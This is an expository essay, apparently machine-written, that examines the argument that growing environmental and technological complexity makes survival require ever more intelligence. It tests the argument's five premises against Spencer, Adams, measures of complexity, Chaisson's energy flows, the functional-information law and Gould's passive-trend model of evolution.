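# Whether growing complexity and exponential technology demand ever more intelligence to survive

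## The argument and its five premises

Since the mid-nineteenth century, several writers have argued that living things, and especially human societies, need more and more intelligence to survive. Intelligence here means the ability to model and predict one's surroundings and to choose actions accordingly. The argument starts from the claim that surroundings grow more complex over time, slowly through evolution and much faster through technology. Anything that is to survive must keep up with this growth. If complexity never stops growing, the intelligence needed to survive never stops growing either, and it eventually exceeds any given level, including the human level.

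A band of foragers must know where game and water will be next month, which plants are poisonous and how the neighbouring band is likely to behave. People in a farming town can do without much of that knowledge, but they must judge how much grain to keep against a bad harvest, when the rains will come and where the waste should go. A state with nuclear weapons has the town's problems on a larger scale, and its officers must also judge, within perhaps half an hour, whether a signal on a warning screen is an attack or a fault. A wrong guess by the officers might kill most of the population, whereas one by the foragers kills a few people or, at worst, the band.

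Told in that order, the three cases make the argument look almost obvious. It needs a good deal more than three cases, though.

### Five premises

The argument has no standard form, and none of the writers below commits to all of it. The following version combines theirs.

1. Local complexity keeps growing. (Local complexity is the amount of organised structure in one region or system, such as a cell, a city or the surface of a planet.)
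2. A survivor must match the complexity it faces.
3. Matching it takes intelligence.
4. Technological change is exponential, and it speeds the growth of complexity. (Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so that the doubling time stays the same.)
5. Nothing caps the process.

The conclusion is that the survival requirement, the least intelligence a given system needs to keep existing in given surroundings, grows without bound.

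Let C(t) be the complexity a survivor faces at time t, and let f(C) be the least intelligence needed to cope with complexity C. The survival requirement is then R(t) = f(C(t)). R can exceed every fixed level only if C does too and f has no upper bound.

Premise 1 alone does not establish even the half about C, because a quantity can grow forever and stay under a ceiling. If you add a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, the total never reaches 1. The half about f rests on premises 2 and 3, and it can fail even while C keeps growing. If a thick wall or a full granary protects against everything past a certain point, f goes flat and the requirement stops rising, however complicated the world becomes. Premise 5 therefore has to rule out a cap on both C and f.

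Premise 4 concerns only how fast the requirement grows. Without it, the requirement could still grow without bound, but perhaps so slowly that nobody would need to care for a million years. Premise 4 is therefore the source of most of the argument's urgency, but is not strictly necessary for its conclusion.

### Who has argued it

The first three premises all appear in the work of Herbert Spencer, a largely self-taught Victorian philosopher. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), he defined life as the "continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations". He used "relation" to mean any regular link between things. For example, a certain scent in a stag's surroundings is linked to the presence of a hunter. The stag survives because its body has a matching link between smelling that scent and running away.

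According to Spencer, an organism dies when something changes outside it and nothing inside it responds. A worm comes to the surface when it feels the vibrations of an approaching mole, but it can't respond to dangers it would have to see or hear, so it gets trodden on. A bird can cope with far more than a worm can, but it doesn't prepare for the seasons and may starve. (Spencer overlooked the birds that hide seeds.) He wrote that life "will continue only while the correspondence continues", which is almost the same as premise 2.

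He argued for premise 1 by comparing habitats. Sea creatures live at a fairly even temperature, and the current brings food to the simplest of them. Land animals have to find food and water and put up with heat and cold. Humans made most of their advances in regions with complicated geography, and have been adding a social environment to the physical one ever since. The growing variety of plants and animals also complicates every species' surroundings.

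This is partly a matter of definition. Spencer counted as a creature's environment only the part of the world that practically concerns it, so an alga's environment is its ditch and an internal parasite's is its host. A bird and a worm in the same field then have different environments, and the bird's is more complex partly because the bird perceives and does more. To that extent, the intelligence comes first and the complexity follows, which does not support the claim that complexity forces intelligence to grow.

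Spencer addressed premise 3 in a later book, *First Principles* (1867), where he held that intelligence appears when the outer relations become "numerous, complex, and remote in time or space". A caterpillar needs only an odour to start eating. The sparrow that takes the caterpillar must combine colour, form, movement and distance. The hawk must do the same from much farther away, with a target that dodges. The man who shoots the hawk knows what hawks do to game birds, how far his gun carries and how far ahead of a flying bird to aim. In *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of a 1996 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called this idea the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that cognition is for coping with complicated surroundings. *Spencer's version*, a later chapter, cautiously claims that Spencer was the first to build a theory of mind around this idea.

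Spencer also knew the main exceptions. A tree may live a thousand years, and a tortoise outlives a dog, though both respond to very little. The trunk and the shell provide buffering, which is passive protection that absorbs disturbances without any decision, and buffering is what would make f go flat. Spencer replied that the general rule still holds, since an oak outlasts a microscopic fungus and a man outlasts a mouse. The oak does live longer, but it is no more intelligent than the fungus.

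He rejected premise 5 outright. "Evolution has an impassable limit," he wrote, because every motion meets resistance and eventually dissipates, as when a spinning top slows down or the Sun loses its heat. He argued that the growth of structure stops well before that, because an organism or a society gains specialised parts only until it has as many as there are distinct external forces to meet.

The American historian Henry Adams added exponential growth to the argument in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. He measured progress by world coal output, counted as usable power, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, an increase of about 64-fold. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a traveller could cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that power every decade gives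 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. Coal and steamers were the only measured evidence for his law. He was openly guessing about the period before 1800, and for the long run he chose a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the last, because it was simple and convenient. He remarked that any other formula would do as well.

John Stuart Mill and two generations after him had expected growth to settle into a stationary state, but the discovery of radium convinced Adams that energy was inexhaustible, which is his version of premise 5. At the current rate, he wrote, bombs "would double in force and number every ten years". He thought the average mind could no longer understand the problem by 1850, and that one more generation of acceleration "would require a new social mind". The mind had kept up for five or ten thousand years, he argued,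 and nothing proved that it would now fail, "but it would need to jump".

That is the closest thing to the full argument before the computer age, but Adams allowed for four outcomes. If the mind behaved like an explosive, it would soon recover its equilibrium; if it behaved like a plant, it would reach its limits of growth. It might also pass through the danger like a comet rounding the Sun, or burn up like a meteoroid. He gave no reason for choosing among these, and in three of the four, either the intelligence required stops rising or the mind does not survive.

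Spencer's account, in which the surroundings act on the mind and the mind responds, left a gap that later writers filled. In *The question of correspondence*, another chapter of his book, Godfrey-Smith contrasts Spencer with the American pragmatist John Dewey, who stressed that thinking also changes the surroundings. Together, the two effects form a loop. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014), an essay on where technology is taking society, gives the clearest modern statement of this loop.

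In this loop, people who model their surroundings better can change them more effectively, because they can predict what an intervention will do. The changed surroundings then pressure people to build even better models, which they use to make further changes. For example, early farmers knew a little about raising plants and animals, enough to settle in one place. Their settlements grew and brought problems that foragers had not had, such as storing goods, forecasting the weather and managing waste. Solving these problems created specialists and new knowledge that people used to build larger settlements, which in turn needed ways to divide labour and trade with strangers.

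Veitas and Weinbaum think the loop now operates globally, and that the ability to model the world has fallen behind the pace of change. They cite the behaviour of financial markets, and write that one person of fairly modest means can now build a nuclear device or develop a lethal biological agent, so a small failure of foresight may have very large effects.

They offer no measurements of the loop, and the farming story supports less than it seems to. People who had come to depend on a harvest had to forecast the rains to survive. People who kept foraging did not acquire that need, though they may have lost their land to farmers, which is a different threat. If the loop is real, it shows that what a survivor needs depends partly on what that survivor has already built.

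Veitas and Weinbaum also do not conclude that survival will keep requiring more intelligence. They distinguish changes people make because something is wrong from changes people make because they want something better. If society avoids both collapse and a forced halt to progress, they expect abundance, in which survival is "a taken-for-granted baseline". Intelligence keeps expanding in that future, but for reasons that have little to do with staying alive.

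### What the words mean

The meaning of "survive" depends on what is surviving. An individual survives by not dying. A lineage survives as long as it has living descendants, even though every member dies, and a species survives as long as any of its lineages does. A civilisation can end while its people carry on. The Maya abandoned most of their great southern cities around the ninth century, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today. "Survive" therefore has two different meanings in an argument that starts with what an animal needs to live through the winter and ends with what a civilisation needs.

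A survival requirement also has a definite size only for a stated period and a stated risk, because no amount of foresight makes survival certain. A village needs little planning for an even chance of lasting ten more years, but a great deal for a 99% chance of lasting a thousand. The requirement therefore rises when we ask for a longer or safer future, even if the surroundings stay the same.

"Intelligence" may belong to one mind or to a group with its tools. Adams considered the average mind inadequate as of 1850, yet in the same chapter he counted the people working on the new forces, who had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, with instruments that amounted to new senses. He expected every American who lived into the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power. Most Americans alive in 2000 could not have run a power station, but they did not need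 to because others could. Similarly, a potter in a farming town may know less about the natural world than any forager did. If a civilisation needs more intelligence, it may get it from more people, better records or machines, without anyone becoming cleverer.

Most of the confusion comes from the word "needed". A town needs its grain store if it would starve without one. A better calendar is useful because it makes hungry years rarer, but the town would last without it. A rich town also produces poets and chess players, whether or not anyone's life depends on them. Two well-known ideas about the future are claims about what gets produced. Under Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technology speeds its own development. The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Both ideas could be true even if the intelligence needed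 to survive stayed the same. That requirement could also rise without the intelligence appearing, in which case whoever had to meet it would not survive.

A quantity is unbounded if it eventually passes every fixed level, however slowly it grows. The base-2 logarithm of the number of years elapsed is unbounded, but it takes about a thousand years to pass 10, about a million to pass 20 and about a billion to pass 30. Over the whole age of the universe it would have reached only about 34. Growth can also be fast at first but bounded, as with logistic growth, which looks exponential early on and then levels off at a ceiling. Exponential growth is both fast and unbounded, but its value is still finite at every date.

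Reaching infinity at a particular date requires hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest formula is C/(T − t), where C is now a constant and T is the date at which the quantity becomes infinite. This is known as a finite-time singularity. The doubling time is always half the time left until T. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to world population and got infinity on 13 November 2026. They used 24 historical estimates, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. In 1960 population was doubling about every 30 years. On the curve the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. Actual population followed the curve until the 1990s and then diverged from it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday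 for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the paper's own margin was plus or minus five and a half years. A curve can evidently fit many centuries of data and still fail to predict the last few decades before its singularity. The argument about survival doesn't need such a date. It concludes that the requirement is unbounded, which is a weaker claim than infinity at a date and much harder to refute by waiting.

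Whether the premises hold depends on these meanings, as two different survivors show. The first is a lineage of bacteria. Environmental complexity does affect bacteria. Lyon notes in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) that microbiologists take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterial genome as a sign of how complex the organism's surroundings are, although the number is an unreliable guide to how complex its behaviour is. But the lineage does not have to foresee a new antibiotic. Suppose the drug kills 999 cells in every 1,000 and the rest happen to carry a mutation that protects them. Ten doublings restore the old numbers, which takes hours in good conditions. Veitas and Weinbaum describe evolution as a whole this way. Very little is lost when an experiment fails, one success makes up for many failures, and nothing has to predict which experiments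 will succeed. A lineage like this can meet new complexity with more copies and more variety, so premise 3 looks doubtful for it.

A civilisation with nuclear weapons cannot lose 999 people in 1,000 and recover by evening. Someone has to foresee the errors it could not recover from, which makes premise 3 much more plausible in those cases. So this civilisation needs more foresight than it did before it built the weapons. Whether it will need still more in a century depends on what it builds next and on how far buffers can replace foresight. For instance, storing warheads apart from their missiles removes much of the pressure to decide within half an hour, without requiring anything more of the officer at the screen.

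## What local complexity is, and whether a law makes it grow

Premise 1 is that local complexity keeps growing. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid this, despite a common objection that disorder must increase, because disorder can fall in one place if it rises by more somewhere else. But premise 1 needs much more than for growth to be possible, and several scientists have looked for a further law that would make complexity grow.

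### Why local order can grow

Entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. Suppose a grid of 100 cells holds 50 particles of cream and 50 of coffee. Only one of the roughly 10^29 possible arrangements puts all the cream in the top half, and nearly all the others look evenly mixed. The entropy of each condition is the logarithm of its number of arrangements, so "all the cream on top" has zero entropy and "evenly mixed" has high entropy. If you keep swapping neighbouring particles at random, the grid ends up mixed because almost every arrangement is mixed. This illustrates the second law, which is that entropy practically never falls in a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings.

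A system that is not closed can lose entropy if its surroundings gain at least as much. Water does this when it freezes outdoors. A gram of water at 0 °C gives off 334 joules of heat as it turns to ice. The entropy carried by the heat equals the heat divided by the absolute temperature. The water, at 273 kelvin, loses 334/273 = 1.22 joules per kelvin. If the air is at −10 °C, or 263 kelvin, it gains 334/263 = 1.27. The water becomes more orderly, but total entropy rises by 0.05 joules per kelvin.

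Living things constantly export entropy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) explains in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* that an adult takes in about 2,700 kilocalories a day as highly ordered food and releases that energy as disordered body heat, at the rate of a 130-watt bulb. The body stays organised while the room gets warmer. The Earth also exports entropy, radiating about twenty low-energy infrared photons into space for every photon of sunlight it absorbs. As long as the Sun shines, thermodynamics does not stop a forest or a city from forming.

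The second law doesn't make local complexity form, either. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical universe that obeys the second law and starts with the same low entropy as ours, but runs down smoothly without producing anything long-lived. Our universe is different because barriers slow the running down. Electrical repulsion between atomic nuclei keeps the universe's hydrogen from turning into iron all at once, and wood can sit in an oxygen atmosphere for centuries because it needs a spark to start burning. These barriers are facts about our physics that the second law does not imply.

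Order is also not the same thing as complexity. Ice is more orderly than water, but few people would call an ice cube complex.

### Three measures and four objects

The physicist Seth Lloyd has collected more than 40 proposed measures of complexity (Solis, 2023, *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*). Three of them illustrate most of the important issues, and a good way to test them is to apply each to a crystal, a gas, a random string of digits and a brain.

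The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a complete description of it. A short loop can print a million 1s. A million coin tosses usually have no pattern, so the program has to contain the whole list and is about a million bits long. The choice of programming language changes the length by no more than a fixed amount, because a program can always include a translator for another language. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit.

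By this measure a crystal is simple, because the program needs only one small block of atoms and the number of times to repeat it. A gas is extremely complex, because the program has to list where every molecule is and how fast it is moving. A brain is also complex, but presumably less so than a gas with as many atoms, because its atoms are bound into cells and molecules that follow patterns. This is therefore a measure of randomness, and a random string scores as high as any string of its length can.

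Effective complexity, an idea from Lloyd and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, is the length of a short description of an object's regularities, leaving out the accidental details. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) discusses a close relative called sophistication, which goes back to Kolmogorov. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists a set of strings in which it is a typical member. A random string has low sophistication because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a very short program can list. A crystal also has low sophistication, because a short program can list a set containing only that crystal. For a brain, the program would have to specify a great deal about neurons and their connections before it could leave the rest to chance.

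Sophistication has a serious flaw, though. If a short, partly random rule generates a system from a simple start, the system's sophistication stays small however intricate it comes to look. This is because the set of likely outcomes can be described by the start, the rule and the number of steps, all of which are short to write down. Even "a trillion steps" takes only 40 bits. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for physical systems only with a limit on how long the programs may run.

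They used a cruder substitute, apparent complexity, which is the compressed file size of a blurred picture. Blurring removes the random detail and keeps the large features. The result therefore depends on how the picture is blurred, and they raise the concern that this choice may reflect the investigator's prejudices. They answer that some choices are natural, since observers see large features more easily than small ones and particles affect only their near neighbours.

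The third measure is the physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. A program that prints a crystal, a gas or a random string finishes quickly. A brain is probably deep, because the shortest way to produce one may be to simulate much of the evolution and growth that led to it, but nobody can check this. Depth also misses some visible structure. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson gives the example of milk tendrils in a cup of coffee. Once a program has the outlines of the tendrils, it can fill in the rest almost at once, so the cup may look complicated without being deep.

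| | Kolmogorov complexity | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | low | low | low |
| Gas, molecule by molecule | very high | low | low |
| Random string | the highest possible for its length | close to zero | low |
| Brain | high, but probably below a gas with as many atoms | high | probably high |

Effective complexity comes closest to local complexity as premise 1 uses the term. The entries for the brain are judgements, however, and not measurements.

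The choice of blur also matters to the argument about survival. An organism needs to track only the features of its surroundings that can feed it or kill it, rather than every molecule. If we blur out the rest, the same field has one complexity for a worm and another for a bird, as it did for Spencer. So anyone who claims that the surroundings have become more complex needs to say for which organism.

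### Cream in coffee

The physicist Carroll had asked at a conference why the interesting patterns seem to come in the middle as cream mixes into coffee, even though entropy rises steadily throughout. Aaronson and colleagues were trying to answer that question.

Aaronson explains why complexity is low at the start and the end. Entropy plausibly sets an upper limit on complexity, so at the start, when entropy is close to zero, complexity must be too. Once the cup is fully mixed, the words "evenly mixed" describe everything about it that isn't random. Neither restriction applies in between, so complexity could become large there, but this reasoning doesn't establish that it does.

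To find out, they built a simulation called the coffee automaton, a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step the program picks a neighbouring pair of unlike particles at random and swaps them. To measure complexity, they replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it, sorted the averages into three shades (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and took the compressed size of the resulting picture. They used the compressed size of the unblurred grid to estimate entropy.

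Entropy rose throughout, while complexity rose and then fell. On larger grids, peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it grew in proportion to the number of cells.

They also ran a control, in which cream particles wandered independently and could share a cell. They proved that complexity always stays low in this version. The average amount of cream in each row depends only on the grid's width and the number of steps, so a program given those two numbers can draw the blurred picture almost perfectly. But the measured complexity of the control also peaked, because of a flaw in how they handled cells on the border between two shades. A few stray particles can tip such a cell either way, so a row of them becomes random speckle, which compresses badly. When they used seven shades and smoothed out the speckle, the peak vanished from the control but remained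 in the main version.

The published result was wrong. A few days after the paper went online, the probability theorist Brent Werness found a serious error, as Aaronson reported in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*. A theorem from 2009 implies that the main version never becomes complex either. The remaining peak was probably more speckle that the correction had missed.

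Real coffee may behave the same way. Carroll commented on Aaronson's earlier post that an undisturbed cup probably mixes quite evenly and stays simple throughout. He had poked the cream with a spoon to get the tendrils in his picture.

Aaronson still thinks that complexity rises and falls in many closed systems, and that he and his co-authors chose a bad example. A better one came up in the comments on the later post. It is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. The magnets all point the same way when the grid is very cold and point at random when it is very hot. At one temperature in between, they form patches of every size, and a blurred picture of the patches would still need a large file.

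If the general idea is right, complexity in a closed system eventually falls, so premise 1 cannot hold there for ever. This hardly threatens the premise on Earth while the Sun lasts. The failed experiment is a greater problem for anyone who thinks that complexity arises automatically as entropy increases, because random mixing alone produced almost none. Where complexity does rise, it need not rise smoothly; Raissa D'Souza, who studies real networks, told Carroll that it can grow, crash and grow again.

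### Energy flow as a measure of complexity

Chaisson does see a trend across the whole of cosmic history. He finds information too hard to define and measure, so he uses energy. His measure, energy rate density, is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. Dividing by mass is essential, because a star handles far more energy than an amoeba does and is surely less complex. The Sun's output is colossal but so is its mass, and each kilogram of it gives off only 0.0002 watts. An average person, over a whole day, manages about 10,000 times as much. Chaisson's main figures, converted to watts per kilogram, are these:

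| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | about 1 |
| Animals | 0.3 to 10 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Human society, world average | 50 |
| Average car | 100 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 200 |
| Newest US fighter jet | 8,200 |

When Chaisson plots such figures against the date each kind of system first appeared, the curve rises faster and faster. The same happens within human history. He estimates that hunter-gatherers used about 3 watts per kilogram of body mass 300,000 years ago, early farmers about 10, and industrial societies about 50.

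Many things that use a lot of energy for their mass are not complex, although the ranking looks sensible as far as the brain. Solis, a physician who writes about big history, found several examples in Chaisson's 2001 book, *Cosmic Evolution*, that don't fit. *Azotobacter*, a common soil bacterium, can reach 1,000 watts per kilogram, more than 60 times the figure for the human brain. *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, reaches 100, while the average plant uses 0.09. Chaisson's explanation for *Azotobacter* is that it uses energy quickly when food is plentiful and shuts down when food is scarce. Solis answers that *E. coli* doesn't form spores, and that plants have dormant periods too.

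Fire is a worse problem for using power per gram as a measure of complexity. By a rough estimate, a candle flame gives off tens of watts from less than a milligram of hot gas, which is more than a million times the brain's power per gram.

Chaisson accepts some of the odd rankings. In the 2001 book he put a Pentium II computer chip at about 10 million watts per kilogram and concluded that it was more complex than a brain, though not more sentient. Solis objects that this is circular. A new medical test has to agree with existing tests before doctors trust it, but Chaisson checks energy rate density only against itself. If the number alone is enough to show that a chip is more complex than a brain, no example could count against the measure.

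It also penalises efficiency, because most published values count all the energy that goes in, including wasted energy. A laptop that did the same work on half the power would score half as much. In Chaisson's own figures, ENIAC, a room-sized computer from the 1940s, scores 6.4 watts per kilogram and a MacBook scores 28. The MacBook calculates around a million times faster, but its score is barely more than four times as high. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s scores 32, slightly more than the MacBook.

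Society's high position depends on what Chaisson counts as its mass. He divides the world's energy use by the mass of the people and leaves out buildings and roads, though he includes the steel when he weighs a car. Including everything humans have built, which weighs roughly a trillion tonnes, would lower society's figure to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, below that of the average plant.

Chaisson would say that we should expect outliers in any measure that covers everything from galaxies to jets, and that the overall trend matters more than any single value. That is fair for a rough survey, but a trend that depends so heavily on which examples are charted can't establish a law, and he doesn't claim to have found a new one. He also reports that energy rate density tends to level off within many kinds of system, so the rising curve is a series of S-curves, each starting higher than the last.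 The overall rise therefore continues only if a new S-curve always follows.

The data do support a weaker claim, that this kind of complexity needs a steady supply of energy because it has to keep rebuilding itself. The human brain, for example, makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20–25% of its energy. But we can't infer how complex something is from its energy supply.

### The law of increasing functional information

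The boldest recent proposal is a law of nature, announced in 2023 by a team led by the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen. Wong and Hazen presented it to general readers in a 2026 book, *Time's Second Arrow*.

It uses a quantity that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. Choose a job, such as binding to a particular molecule, and a standard of performance. Let F be the fraction of all possible configurations that do the job at least that well. The functional information is then

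I = −log₂(F).

Functional information, I, measures how rare good-enough configurations are. If 1 configuration in 1,024 is good enough, then F = 1/1,024, and I is 10 bits because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. If we raise the standard until only 1 in 2,048 passes, I rises to 11 bits. If half are good enough, I is 1 bit, and if all are, it is 0.

The proposed law is that functional information increases in any system where many configurations form and are selected for some function. Wong and colleagues apply it beyond biology. Stars built up the chemical elements from little more than hydrogen and helium. About 20 minerals condensed around ageing stars, and more than 5,900 are now known on Earth. In these cases "function" can simply mean stability, so the configurations that last are the ones selected. According to Carnegie Science, Wong compared the process at a press briefing to the history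 of cocktails, in which bartenders have tried many mixtures and kept the few that taste good.

The best evidence comes from the laboratory. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* recounts how Szostak made a collection of short RNA strands, picked out those that bound to a chosen target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. The functional information of the best strands rose towards the theoretical maximum. Hazen and Szostak later saw it rise in a computer simulation too, sometimes in sudden jumps.

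Functional information has a maximum, which matters for the argument about survival. Suppose a system has N possible configurations. If at least one of them does the job, F can't be smaller than 1/N, so I can't be larger than log₂(N). An RNA strand of 10 units, each one of four kinds, has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so its functional information can't exceed 20 bits, however long selection continues.

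Functional information can therefore grow without bound only if the number of possible configurations does too, and each extra bit of the maximum requires doubling that number. Small increases in size are enough to do this. Adding one unit to the RNA strand multiplies the possibilities by four and raises the maximum by 2 bits, so a strand of 500,000 units could in principle hold a million bits. For the maximum to keep rising, the system has to keep getting bigger or adding new kinds of parts.

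Wong and colleagues think life may be able to do this, while the non-living examples "seem bounded". They also offer the more cautious explanation that life has so many possible configurations that it has explored hardly any. A strand of 100 RNA units has about 10^60 possible sequences, far more than could ever have formed on Earth. Life could therefore look open-ended for billions of years even if it has a limit.

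Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, suggest how the space of possibilities might keep expanding. They conjecture that organisms come to carry coded descriptions of patterns in their own behaviour, much as genes do, and that no fixed code can express everything that is physically possible. In their view, major transitions such as the origin of cells with nuclei resolved this tension by introducing new ways to encode information, which created new possibilities. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman similarly told Quanta Magazine that "the biosphere is creating its own possibilities." These ideas suggest how growth could continue but don't show that it must.

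#### What the critics say

Root-Bernstein (2024) soon criticized the law in a letter to the same journal, *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024), Wong, Bartlett and colleagues describe her as objecting that their phrase "selection for" doesn't match how selection works in evolutionary biology. They call this objection a matter of semantics. They agree that biological selection is just uneven survival and reproduction, with no agent steering it towards a goal. They also maintain that their law readily allows simple things to remain common.

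This reply makes the law easier to defend, but less useful for premise 1. If bacteria can stay simple and abundant while complexity increases elsewhere, the law doesn't imply that any particular survivor must become more complex.

In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, the biologist Michael Lynch (2025) attacked a wider group of papers by physicists, chemists and geologists who believed they had found new principles of evolution. He said these scientists showed no awareness of a theoretical framework that evolutionary biologists have had for decades.

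Other critics doubt that anyone can test the law. Sara Walker, who helped to develop a rival theory of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she couldn't see what to look for in an experiment or how to control it. Hazen concedes that functional information is impossible to calculate for most physical objects, including a single living cell. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, where nobody can calculate exactly how every asteroid moves but engineers can still steer spacecraft through. This comparison makes the law look easier to test than it is, because engineers find out within months if their approximation was bad, while nothing comparable would expose a bad estimate of the functional information in a cell.

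Wong and colleagues propose one test, on Saturn's moon Titan, which has a dense atmosphere of nitrogen and methane and no known life. They suggest that Titan's surface chemistry may have come to favour graphene, a form of carbon that can store hydrogen and so might help replenish the methane. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for it. Graphene would be a striking find, but failing to find it would be weak evidence against the law, because a supporter could reply that selection on Titan was too weak for the law to apply.

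This points to what seems to be the law's main weakness. If the set of possible configurations stays the same and selection keeps favouring better performance, the fraction of configurations that perform at least as well as the current best has to shrink, so functional information has to rise. That follows from the definition, without a new law of nature. But selection isn't guaranteed to keep favouring better performance. Wong and colleagues themselves list cases in which evolution slows or stops, such as a planet that freezes or an environment that hardly changes.

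Functional information can also rise while its carrier becomes simpler. When food is scarce or speed is an advantage, selection can favour shorter genomes. Wong and colleagues note that an organism may then lose whole functions while its functional information for the function under selection rises. Functional information also depends on which function is being measured. As Wong said in Nautilus' *Time Brings Order to the Universe*, a coffee cup has much more of it as a container for hot drinks than as a paperweight, because many more arrangements of the same atoms would hold down paper. We therefore have to decide which functions to count before we can add up the functional information of a survivor's surroundings and see whether the total is growing.

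### What premise 1 may claim

Part of Premise 1 is reasonable. Local complexity can grow wherever there is a steady supply of usable energy, and it has grown in some places. By any reasonable measure of organised structure, the most complex things on Earth today are far more complex than anything here four billion years ago. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't prevent this growth, and selection by nature or by engineers is a plausible cause of it.

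The argument can't rely on a law that makes complexity grow everywhere or for ever. Chaisson's curve and the law of increasing functional information both allow for complexity to level off, and the forecaster Theodore Modis has argued that it is at its peak now. Whether the growth continues is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between organisms and technology.

The complexity that a given survivor faces, which the argument called C(t), also differs from that of the most complex thing in existence. Cities and computers have made the maximum far higher, but C(t) may hardly have changed for a microbe in rock a kilometre underground.

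## Whether evolution drives living things towards greater complexity

The maximum complexity of living things has risen over time, and the average probably has too. Both can rise without natural selection pushing lineages towards complexity. The argument that survival demands ever more intelligence depends on something like that push, because it would mean that lineages which stay simple tend to do worse.

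### A random walk beside a wall

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained in *Full House* (1996) how life could become more complex even if evolution didn't favour complexity. He used the analogy of a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunkard is as likely to lurch one way as the other, but he can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter. Gould argued that life began beside a similar wall, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. Lineages that wandered at random could therefore go far only towards greater complexity.

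Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall of minimum complexity, and every hundred thousand years each takes one random step towards greater or lesser complexity, except that none can pass the wall. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 steps from the wall and the farthest is probably around 33. After 10,000 steps, the distances are about 80 and 330. Both keep growing indefinitely, but ever more slowly, even though moving in either direction gives a lineage no advantage. Lineages are still most common close to the wall.

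Real life looks much like this. Gould accepted that mammals are more complex than bacteria, but bacteria are still the most common organisms, with roughly 10^30 cells alive today. So premise 1 could hold for the most complex organism, whose complexity could even grow without limit, while nothing pushed other organisms away from the wall.

### Testing for a push

Biologists call this kind of spread a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages tend to become more complex even when they are far above the lower limit on complexity. Both trends raise average complexity, so the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed other ways to tell them apart in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994).

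One test for a general push towards complexity is whether the minimum has risen, since such a push should make even the simplest lineages more complex. Bacteria still exist, so by this test the trend for life as a whole looks passive. But the test is weak because it would miss a push that acted only on animals. A better test is to compare ancestors with their descendants, in lineages well above the lower limit on complexity, and count how often complexity increased and how often it decreased. Without a push, increases and decreases should be about equally common. Where fossils don't show who descended from whom, a biologist can take a group that arose well above that limit and check whether its members are spread evenly or have a long tail on the complex side.

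McShea measured the complexity of mammal backbones by how much their vertebrae differed from one another. When he compared ancestors with descendants, he found that increases and decreases in complexity were about equally common. In 1996 he reviewed the evidence for animals in general and concluded, "Something may be increasing. But is it complexity?" (quoted in Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000, *Evolution of Biological Complexity*). *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* cites a similar finding from the fossil record. By several measures, complexity has hardly grown in the last 550 million years, apart from a large jump at the start, when most of the main animal groups appeared.

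The best evidence that evolution drives living things towards greater complexity comes from crustaceans. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills reported in 2008 that many crustacean lineages had independently evolved a greater variety of specialised limbs, which is hard to explain by chance. So evolution does drive complexity upwards in some cases. But the same drive doesn't act on mammal backbones, so the crustacean evidence doesn't justify premise 1's claim about all living things.

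### Parts that drift apart

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later argued that complexity tends to rise even without selection. In *Biology's First Law* (2010) they give the example of a new picket fence. The pickets start out alike, but over the years one loses its paint, another cracks and a third grows moss, so the fence ends up with many different parts. McShea and Brandon call this tendency the zero-force evolutionary law, by analogy with Newton's first law, which describes how a body moves when no force acts on it.

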